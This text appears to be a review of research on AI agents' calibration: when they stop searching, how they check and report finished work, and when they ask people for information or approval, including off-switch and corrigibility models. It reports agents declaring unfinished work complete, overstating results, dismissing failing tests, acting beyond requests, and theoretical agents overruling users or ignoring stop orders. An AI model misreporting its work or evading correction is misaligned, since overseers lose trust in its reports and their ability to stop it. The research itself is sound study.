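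Telling the agents about limits and penalties helped to separate the other explanations. When the prompt stated the budget, the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly answered on the last permitted action. When the budget rose from eight actions to sixteen, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their tool calls on a failing source, but were right no more often. Agents would behave this way if searching carried no penalty. But adding a penalty of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, did not make them stop earlier, which fits training or habit better. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question once the prompt stated the penalty, whatever evidence it had. The same prompt also stated that unanswered questions counted as wrong, so the penalty may not have been the reason.

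To see whether evidence affected stopping, the researchers compared runs at the same step, some with only useless results so far and others with a useful result earlier. An agent that stops because its source has failed should answer more often in the first group. None of the four open-weight models did so without help. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, partly did, but it still used up its budget in 45% of the cases where it had judged five results in a row useless. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggests one possible reason for this persistence. In its simulated searches, having already worked on a dead end could keep agents on the same path, an effect that the longer text in their context did not fully explain.

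None of these experiments tested a remedy that would work only if underconfidence were the problem. Researchers could pause an agent at a fixed step, make copies of it answer immediately to measure its true success rate, and then give half of the original runs that rate and a stated price per call. If the informed agents stopped sooner and lost less, underconfidence had been prolonging their search. If they had already estimated the rate correctly, or kept searching anyway, better calibration would not have helped them stop.

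## Checking finished work and declaring it done

While a searching agent reads evidence that other people wrote, an agent that has just finished a program usually has to produce its own evidence by writing a test, running it and interpreting the output. It then commits by reporting that the task is complete. How much to trust that report depends on whether the checks would have come out differently if the work had been wrong.

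### What a passing test is worth

The likelihood ratio of a passing test is the probability that correct work passes divided by the probability that incorrect work passes. Multiplying the odds that the work was correct before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. In the database example, the ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or nine. If correct and incorrect work pass equally often, the ratio is one and a pass doesn't change the odds.

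Work can be wrong because of a slip, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended, or a misreading, where the agent intended the wrong thing. Tests the agent writes for its own code can catch slips but not misreadings, because the agent builds the same misreading into the results it expects. If a share m of wrong work comes from misreadings, at least that share of wrong work will pass, so the likelihood ratio for a pass cannot exceed 1/m however many tests the agent writes.

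Suppose that half of an agent's work is correct, and that misreadings cause four-fifths of its mistakes and slips cause the rest. Correct work always passes the tests, and each test independently catches 90% of slips. The agent assumes that every mistake is a slip, so each time its work passes a test, it multiplies the odds that the work is correct by ten.

| Passing tests | Probability of being right, as the agent sees it | Actual probability |
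|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 54.9% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 55.5% |

The agent soon becomes almost certain, while the actual probability can never rise above 55.6%.

An agent that overrates a test can also run it when it should skip it, as the database example showed. If every correct plan and 82% of wrong ones pass a self-written test, running the test and acting if the plan passes has an expected loss of 18.9, compared with 15 for redoing the plan straight away.

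*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a real test that passed both a correct repair and a faulty one. In Django, a web framework, an output wrapper's flush command did not flush the underlying output. The project's official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again, and then checks that the output received a flush at some point. Devstral Small 2 repaired the command. Qwen3-Coder-30B left it broken but made every write trigger a flush, so the test still passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes before calling the command, Qwen's version failed and Devstral's passed. Qwen's patch also crashed on outputs with no flush method, which had worked before. The project's developers wrote this test, so even an independently written test can pass a faulty repair. The study used small models and few tasks, so it can explain how such failures happen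 but not how common they are.

### Stopping with time to spare

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) measured how often agents declare unfinished work complete. They gave nine recent models 69 programming tasks totaling 574 steps. A typical step is to update a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language. The agent has two to four hours for each step, starts from the code it left after the previous one, and never sees the tests used to grade its work. Each model attempted every task four times, and 65% of steps failed.

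Agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the models the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of its time budget. When a model passed a step on some attempts and failed it on others, the passing and failing attempts took about equally long.

To find out why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 2,157 final reports without showing it which model wrote them or whether the step had passed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and mentioned no unfinished or failing parts. In another 26%, it named a failing check or missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents blamed the time limit in 3% of failed steps and left no final report in the remaining 19%.

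False confidence in the finished work could explain the 52%, but not the 26%, where the agent had already identified a problem. The benchmark gave no reward for stopping early, so an agent with any doubt and a useful check available should have continued. An agent that stopped anyway may have been nearly certain, may have been unable to think of another useful check, or may have been rewarded for finishing during training. Nobody asked the agents for a probability, so an agent that reported completion could have been 60% or 99% confident.

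Agents also reported completion in 73% of the steps that passed. The likelihood ratio of such a report is therefore 73/52, or 1.4, which raises the chance that a step passed from 35% to 43%. Of the steps that agents reported complete, 57% had failed. This share varies widely between models, and the published failure rates can be used to calculate how informative each model's reports were.

| Model | Steps that failed | Steps that failed after a report of completion | Likelihood ratio of the report |
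|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 1.4 |

Most of the difference between 26% and 82% comes from how often the models fail. If Opus's reports had been only as informative as Grok's, 36% of the steps it reported complete would have failed, instead of 26%. Opus's reports are more informative because they disclose gaps more often. They did so for 68% of its failed steps, compared with 52% for Fable and at most 37% for any other model. But both Claude models also stopped with time left, so disclosing gaps more often did not go along with persistence.

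The agents behind some of these reports may reasonably have thought they had done what the user asked. About a fifth of the steps asked for faster code, and to pass, the code had to run faster than a reference solution that the agents couldn't see. In 88% of the failures on these steps, the output was correct but the code was too slow.

### What the successful runs checked against

Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two of the public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

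The main difference in successful runs of the same steps was that the agent compared its work with something other than its own expectations. In a task on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, Opus 5.5 built an established conformance suite from packages already on the machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version against only one existing implementation, OpenSSL, and failed. In another task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. A successful run made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

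Checks like these have a higher likelihood ratio because they can fail when the agent has misread the task. The comparisons use selected runs, though, so they don't prove that better checks caused the successes. In a stronger attempt, the agent might write both better code and better checks.

In other runs, the agent had evidence of the defect and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation called for zero. It accepted the result because the inherited code behaved the same way, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the official specification in its workspace gave the opposite order. Fable's type checker flagged 11 methods, and Fable judged them acceptable. These agents already had informative results and gave them too little weight,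 so a better test would not have helped.

### The final result of a self-written test

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what a passing test shows when the agent wrote the test itself. Ten agents built 73 software features in 263 stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, and the agents never saw the results.

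Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behavior, barely more than the 50.4% rate across all stages. When an agent's own tests were failing, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages where its own tests passed and 68.1% where they failed.

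Such totals mix easy stages with hard ones, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents working on the same stage of the same task. In these comparisons, 52.9% of stages succeeded after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. The overall figures imply that agents finished with a passing self-test in 77% of successful stages and 70% of failed ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-tests are least reliable at this point, but the tests are about as uninformative as before. The main difference is that a stage is less likely to succeed after a failed one, regardless of its self-test result.

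| Previous stage | Success rate, all stages | Success rate after a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A passing self-test raises the chance that a stage is correct by one or two percentage points, whether the previous stage succeeded or failed. But an agent has to know which of these happened to estimate that chance correctly, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. If an agent wrongly assumes that its previous stage succeeded, it will believe it has a 71% chance of being right when the true figure is under 25%, even if it interprets its passing test perfectly. Learning to interpret tests better would not remove this overconfidence, because it comes from what the agent believed before the test.

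Writing tests can still help an agent, even though the likelihood ratio is low. An agent usually edits its code until its tests pass, and it may fix many mistakes on the way, which raises the overall success rate. But this also means that almost all work, right or wrong, ends with a pass. The ratio of 1.1 measures only how much someone learns from that final result. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, reach a similar conclusion from sequences of 20 programming requests drawn from 140 projects. Agents relied on their own tests when they submitted work, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake.

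In matched groups, 50.4% of stages succeeded when the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, compared with 38.5% when they covered only some. But a test can cover the right behavior and expect the wrong result. In 239 stages that did not follow a failure, the agent's checks covered every criterion and its tests passed, yet the code failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures. Wang and colleagues examined the first hidden-test requirement that the code missed in 60 of the 239 stages. The written specifications stated it outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14, so the agents could have found all of these requirements before they stopped.

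In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent dismissed the failure, writing that it was unrelated to its change or had existed before. Some dismissals were probably right, since nearly half of the stages with failing self-tests passed the hidden tests. But the agents should have checked by running the same test on the starting code, which would easily show whether the failure was already there. They did so in only 23 of the 321 stages.

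### A fresh look at the same evidence

Robots make it easier to see what evidence an agent had when it declared success, because much of that evidence is in the camera images. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents controlling simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as standing up a row of dominoes so that they would topple in sequence. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, declared success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. The published rates imply that both also declared success in nearly every episode where they succeeded. Their declarations therefore have likelihood ratios of only 1.2 and 1.4, similar to those of the coding agents' completion reports.

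Bai and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the task and the last images that the acting agent had received. This judge rejected 70.2% of Claude Code's false declarations and confirmed 95.4% of its true ones. For Codex, it rejected 80.9% and confirmed 98.7%. A confirmation from the judge multiplies the odds that the agent succeeded by 3.2 for Claude Code and 5.2 for Codex. These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out one that neither agent solved and six where a still image often doesn't show the outcome, such as playing a tune, so the judge would do worse across all 30.

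For Codex, the judge was the same model looking at the same images, so the model had the evidence and was able to interpret it when it falsely declared tasks done. In one run, Codex noted that a domino had fallen during handling but still declared the row complete. The fresh judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain. The acting agent has a long history in its context and must choose what to do next, whereas the judge only has to decide whether the task succeeded. Either difference could matter, and the experiment does not separate them. It also does not show what probability of success Codex would have stated if asked just before it finished.

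Bai and colleagues also tried automatically checking individual grasps and placements. Reporting failed actions to the agent reduced the share of failed episodes in which it declared success from 87.5% to 81.2%, but the success rate stayed at 73.3%. A robot can carry out each action correctly and still fail the task, so checking the actions provides little information about whether the task succeeded.

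A fresh judge is much less useful for code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Unlike a fallen domino in a photograph, a misread requirement may show up only when someone runs the code on the right case. Kaddour and colleagues likewise found that reviewers who could read a patch but not run it ranked patches poorly, even when told to look for bugs.

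Outside information made a bigger difference. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the share of newly failing tests they repaired in the next round rose from 8–30%, depending on the model, to 28–60%. So the agents could fix many of the mistakes in work they had declared finished, once they had a reason to keep working. When the researchers rejected some correct work at random, the false alarms did little damage, as the work was still correct after about 98% of the needless repair rounds.

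### Completion claims in real use

Benchmarks fix the task and hide the tests, so they may not reflect what happens when a developer works alongside an agent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

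Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of episodes over time, but the number of episodes per developer message fell, so false reports may not have become more common. The study cannot establish the rate of false completion claims because it leaves out false claims that no developer noticed, mistakes that developers fixed without mentioning them, and accurate reports. It also did not measure confidence. In nearly half of the misreporting episodes, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the conversation.

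Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' claims with the record of what the agents had done. They began with reports that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported when users challenged them. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

Many of these claims followed a real check, but of something other than what the agent claimed. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds and the agent wrote that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Another agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong branch and wrote "Done". The tests were evidence that the code worked, but they would have passed whichever branch it was pushed to, so they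 were no evidence that it had reached the right one.

These cases can't show how common such claims are, because they depend on a challenge and an admission. Yang and colleagues therefore annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This is not a task failure rate, because a report usually contains several claims and some of the unsupported ones may have been true. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for their automatic detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

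The comparison with records shows that agents often claim more than their evidence supports, which a failed hidden test alone cannot establish. But it does not show what the agents believed, because an agent that is certain its plugin works could make the same claim as one that habitually writes optimistic summaries.

Another model could use the records to catch many of the false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the work that preceded it. When they asked only for any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. When they added guidance on common patterns, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the code, it found 87.0% and raised fewer false alarms.

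## What a question to a person is worth

An agent's own tests cannot show that it has misread a request, because it builds the same misreading into the tests. The person who made the request could often clear up the misreading in a sentence, but answering takes that person's time. Deciding whether to ask is therefore partly like deciding whether any other information is worth gathering, but an agent may also need to ask for permission, which isn't a piece of information.

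### Facts, preferences and permission

An agent may lack a fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means, or not know a preference, such as whether the user would rather pay more or change planes. It may also know what to do but lack permission to do it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates requests for missing information from requests for approval in 156 short scenarios about agents that edit files, send messages and make purchases. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. That instruction covers moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but the agent may need approval to delete it permanently, even though it knows everything relevant about the file.

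A reply that settles one kind of question may not settle another. When agents simply asked for permission, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led them to act in 117 of 120 cases. The same reply led them to act in only a third of cases when they asked about timing, because it doesn't specify when to act.

An agent can calculate the value of information in the same way for facts and preferences. Dong and colleagues treat the user's goals and preferences as a hidden state, so the agent can work out how each possible answer would change its choice. In practice, the agent may find a fact elsewhere, such as in a file, but only the user can supply a preference that they have never expressed or revealed.

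Valuing a question only for the information it provides leaves out permission. Suppose an agent is certain that its user would approve a purchase. No answer it expects would change its choice, so the question has no value as information and, by this measure, the agent should buy without asking. Many people would object that it should still ask, because the money belongs to the user and being right about someone's wishes doesn't give the agent the authority to act on them. On this view, the user's approval gives the agent the right to buy, even if it tells the agent nothing new.

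Decision theory can accommodate the objection in two ways. A designer can attach a penalty to every unapproved action, including those that turn out well. Even an agent certain of approval will then ask whenever the penalty exceeds the downside of asking, although a large enough benefit from acting at once can outweigh the penalty. The designer can instead make approval a constraint, which rules out unapproved actions however large the benefit.

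Pochampally's annotators seem to treat missing permission more as a penalty than as a hard constraint. In 12 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the user's instruction, the share of annotators' votes for going ahead fell from 81% to 53% when the instruction no longer asked for the action. The ten AI models treated the missing request as close to a hard constraint, and their rates of choosing to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The annotators were three computer science students, so the comparison is weak evidence of what users in general want.

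### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can let a person veto an action it is considering. The agent wants what is best for the person. The person knows U, the action's value to them, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it.

The agent moves first. It can act without consulting anyone, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait. The person then either lets the agent act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

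A rational person lets the action go ahead only if U is at least zero, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. An agent that decides alone has to choose before it learns U, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the agent would otherwise have acted, this gain is the expected harm that the person would prevent. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, the gain is the expected benefit from actions the person would allow. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the agent is certain of the sign of U. Uncertainty about the size of U alone creates no gain, so an agent that knows an action is worth either 5 or 50 gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

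Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. The expected value of acting is 9 − 4 = 5. The expected value of deferring to a person is 9, because the person blocks the action in the bad case. Deferring therefore gains 4. An agent that puts the probability of the good case at 0.99 calculates 9.5 for acting and 9.9 for deferring, a gain of only 0.4. If asking reduces the value by 1, the agent acts without asking.

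| Agent's belief (truth: 0.90) | Gain it expects from deferring | What it does if asking costs 1 | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4 | Acts | 5 |
| 0.90 | 4 | Asks | 8 |
| 0.50 | 5 | Asks | 8 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Drops the action | 0 |

An extremely doubtful agent also skips the question, because it sees almost no chance that the person would approve. The loss from that mistake is 8 here, compared with 3 from overconfidence.

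If asking had no cost, all four agents would ask. In the original game, false confidence does no harm as long as the agent isn't completely certain. It becomes harmful when answers have a cost or the person can be wrong. A penalty for acting without approval can offset the effect of false confidence. With a penalty of 1, the agent whose belief is 0.99 values asking at 1.4, which is more than the cost of 1, so it asks.

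Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a designer who deliberately makes an agent less certain than its evidence warrants. In their simulation, this agent deferred more readily but produced less value for the person. Value peaked when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating the uncertainty lost more value when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### When the person can be wrong

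The game assumes the person never blocks a good action or approves a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax this assumption with the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it should do and the toddler's decision would reveal little about whether it was doing it. In general, the incentive to defer grows with the agent's uncertainty and shrinks as the person's decisions become more random.

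Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small rate of user error can make asking worse than acting. An assistant is considering a hotel booking whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a user who never errs is worth 40.5. If the user answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

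That margin is small because the worst outcome is only −10. In the example with +10 and −40, deferring to the person is better than acting until the person's error rate reaches 31%. But an agent that puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.99, when it is really 0.90, stops deferring at an error rate of 3.9%, even when asking carries no penalty. If the person errs 5% of the time, this agent acts without asking and loses more than 3 in true expected value.

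Neth also points out that an agent that defers must follow the answer, while one that merely learns the answer can still do as it likes. With an error rate of 5%, the agent that started at 0.99 would still be 84% sure after hearing "no". It would value acting at about 2, so it would overrule the person. If it had started from the correct 0.90, it would be only 32% sure and would obey.

The assistant may be right to overrule a mistaken user if its initial beliefs are sound. But designers built the game around uncertainty because they could not specify human preferences correctly, and Neth argues that specifying the right initial beliefs about them is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that some agents, including those that give extra weight to the worst case, would not value even free, accurate information because of the risk that it will mislead them.

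### When each side knows something different

The person in the original game knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an agent has code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

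| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best policy is therefore sometimes to act without asking, even though both the agent and the person are rational and there is no penalty for asking.

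The agent can remove the problem by telling the person which code it has. The person then knows everything and approves only the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person. Partial measures are less dependable, because in some games giving the person more information or allowing a limited message makes the agent defer less. What an agent includes in a request for approval can therefore matter as much as whether it asks.

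### When asking has a price or the agent's values are wrong

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens when giving feedback takes effort and the game lasts more than one round. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) The paper gives the example of a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug or touches each cushion. The robot would never do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be nearly useless. Asking for approval of one long plan would save time, but people make more mistakes when they judge complicated plans, so the robot may have to ask more questions to get reliable answers.

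In a longer game, where the agent can make another proposal in the next round, an order to switch off shows only that the current proposal was bad, so the agent may prefer to stay on and try another. If the person can also reply "wait", the agent again has an incentive to obey an order to switch off, because a person who wanted another proposal would have said "wait".

A wrong reward function is harder to repair. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which continuing is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One agent in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 or 54 instead. Both values are positive, so the faulty agent ignores an order to stop, and more uncertainty about which case holds would not help. Overall, a faulty agent continues in the harmful case 5% of the time, which is enough to make the person lose on average.

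Errors in the agent's model can also make it too obedient. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot whose model omits things the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes things that don't matter to the person obeys more.

Carey favours hard-coding obedience to a stop command, because a small module is easier to verify than a set of beliefs and values. In the example, the person then has a strategy with an expected payoff of 0.9. But the loss returns if the agent can find a way to avoid the off switch.

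*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds the constraint into the agent's goals. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Waiting for the person scores +1 on deference, and acting alone scores −1. The weight on deference is large enough for this difference to outweigh any combination of the other terms, which is possible because the value of the task has an upper limit. The agent therefore waits whenever it can in the one-round game, however sure it is that the action is good.

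Overconfidence about the task cannot make such an agent skip the question. Unlike an agent that asks in order to learn, it also waits when the answer is obvious, because none of the five terms penalizes taking up the person's time. Its designer has to decide which actions need approval. Waiting does not guarantee a good outcome, but Nayebi proves that the person benefits on average if they reliably stop actions they expect to be worse than switching off, and if switching off does no harm on average.

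### The cost of interrupting someone

How much a question burdens a person depends on when it arrives. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to LookOut, a Microsoft system that helped people schedule meetings. The system could do nothing, open a dialog with the user, or act by itself. Knowt's study guide to the paper describes the resulting rule, which sets two thresholds on the probability that the user has a given goal. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

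The action worth +10 or −40 has thresholds of the same kind. Let p be the probability of the good outcome. Without asking, the agent would drop the action when p is below 0.8, so asking gains 10p. It would act when p is above 0.8, so asking gains 40(1 − p). If asking lowers the payoff by 1, the agent should ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.975. If the person is concentrating on something else and asking lowers the payoff by 5, the range shrinks to 0.50 to 0.875.

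At a true probability of 0.90, the agent should therefore ask if the person is free and act without asking if the person is busy. If the action can wait, the agent may do better to ask later. LookOut also adjusted its timing, using a curve that related an email's length to how long users preferred the system to wait. Mohanty (2020) notes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that Horvitz let how harmful an unwanted action was considered vary with the user's attention and the space on the screen.

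### Several agents and one person

When one person supervises several agents, one agent's question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for it or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question and carry on while it waits. The person is free in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. Each delay, search, notification and answer carries a penalty.

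An agent doesn't know whether the records contain what it needs. If they do with probability p, and each search would then find it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Every failed search makes it more likely that the information isn't there. Wang and colleagues prove that, for an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds on the number of failed searches, one for sending the question and one for giving up the search while the question is pending. After sending the question, the agent should keep searching while the person is busy as long as q(k) × (η + w/a) exceeds the cost of a search. Here q(k) is the probability that the next search succeeds after k failures, η is the cost of an answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, and a is the probability that the person is free in a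 given period. The expression in brackets is what a successful search would save.

In one of their examples, p is 0.6, α and a are 0.5, an answer and a period's delay each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. An agent with a pending question should give up searching after five failures. It should send the question at once if the notification costs 1.5 or less, after three failures if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. An agent that wrongly believes p is 0.9 would give up only after seven failures, so overconfidence about finding an answer lengthens the search.

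An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because it loses less time while it waits. In another example, under the best policy, one unit of independent work raises the probability that the person has to answer, from 0.50 to 0.75. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge an agent.

#### How a needless question causes delay

Suppose the person is free in half of all periods. One agent, which loses 1 unit of value per period of delay, asks for a delivery date it could have found in its records. Another, which loses 4 units per period, needs a specification that only the person knows. If the person answers the needless question first, then on average the second agent waits two extra periods and loses 8 units. A calculation based only on the first agent's task omits this loss.

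If both agents really need the person, answering the urgent question first reduces the extra cost to 2. Wang and colleagues call this extra cost the pairwise price of shared attention. Their coordinating policy estimates a plan's total cost by summing the cost of each task alone and the price for every pair, then chooses the plan with the lowest estimate among those it finds.

They also prove that no priority score calculated from each task alone can always put the questions in the right order. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With just these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first. A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, so the person can get to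 the third task sooner.

#### A test with language models

In a case study, GPT-6.1 Sol did purchasing tasks in sets of four. For each purchase, it had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that met a delivery deadline the buyer had not stated. A search returned six documents, but they contained the deadline only if the search succeeded. A scripted person supplied the deadline when asked. Wang and colleagues compared their coordinating policy with one that ignored the delay each question caused other agents, and with two simple rules.

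| Person free | Price of a search | Coordinated | Ignores other agents | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The figures are average total costs, so lower is better. Coordination helped most when the person was rarely free and searches had a high cost. Each search then had only a 24% chance of success, too low to justify searching for the agent's own task alone, so agents that ignored one another never searched and asked four questions per set. Coordinating agents made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set, because a successful search also left the person free to help another agent. The average cost reduction was 11.2%, but it varied widely and there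 were only ten sets. The theoretical model predicts a 9.4% reduction, which makes a chance result less likely.

A separate program decided when to search and when to ask, so the case study did not test the language model's judgement on those decisions. GPT-6.1 Sol also made no mistakes in reading the documents. In simulations, wrong estimates of how often searches succeed or how often the person is free raised the policy's average cost to at most 0.74% above the optimum, though the worst case was 10.3% above it.

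The model leaves out false confidence in an answer, because its agents can never act on a guess. If they could, miscalibration would also put the queue in the wrong order. Suppose two agents each face the action worth +10 or −40, and the person has time for one question. One agent believes the probability of a good outcome is 0.99 when it is really 0.90, and the other believes it is 0.90 when it is really 0.99. If the person goes by how much each agent reports it would gain from an answer, the person will help the doubtful agent, which reports 4, over the confident agent, which reports 0.4. The confident agent then acts alone, and the two earn a combined 14.9 on average. They would have earned 18.5 if the person had answered the confident agent instead.

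## How often agents ask when they should

To measure whether agents ask at the right times, researchers must first decide which questions the agents should have asked. Three benchmarks from 2026 do this in different ways. HiL-Bench removes facts from a task and checks whether the agent asks for them. DelegationBench compares the agent's choices with those of human annotators, and Ask2Decide computes how much each missing fact could change the best plan.

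### Gaps that surface during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) plants 1,131 gaps in 150 coding tasks and 150 database queries, usually three to five per task. Missing values, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick", make up 42% of the gaps. Another 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, and 22% are instructions that contradict each other. The agent can't look up or guess the answers, but it can ask a simulated colleague. The colleague answers any question that targets one of the gaps and otherwise says only that the question is irrelevant.

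An agent usually has to start work before it can notice a gap. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description.

Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions on precision, the share of questions that target a gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Their main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

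Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

In the table, an agent solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and task type | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
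|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
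| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

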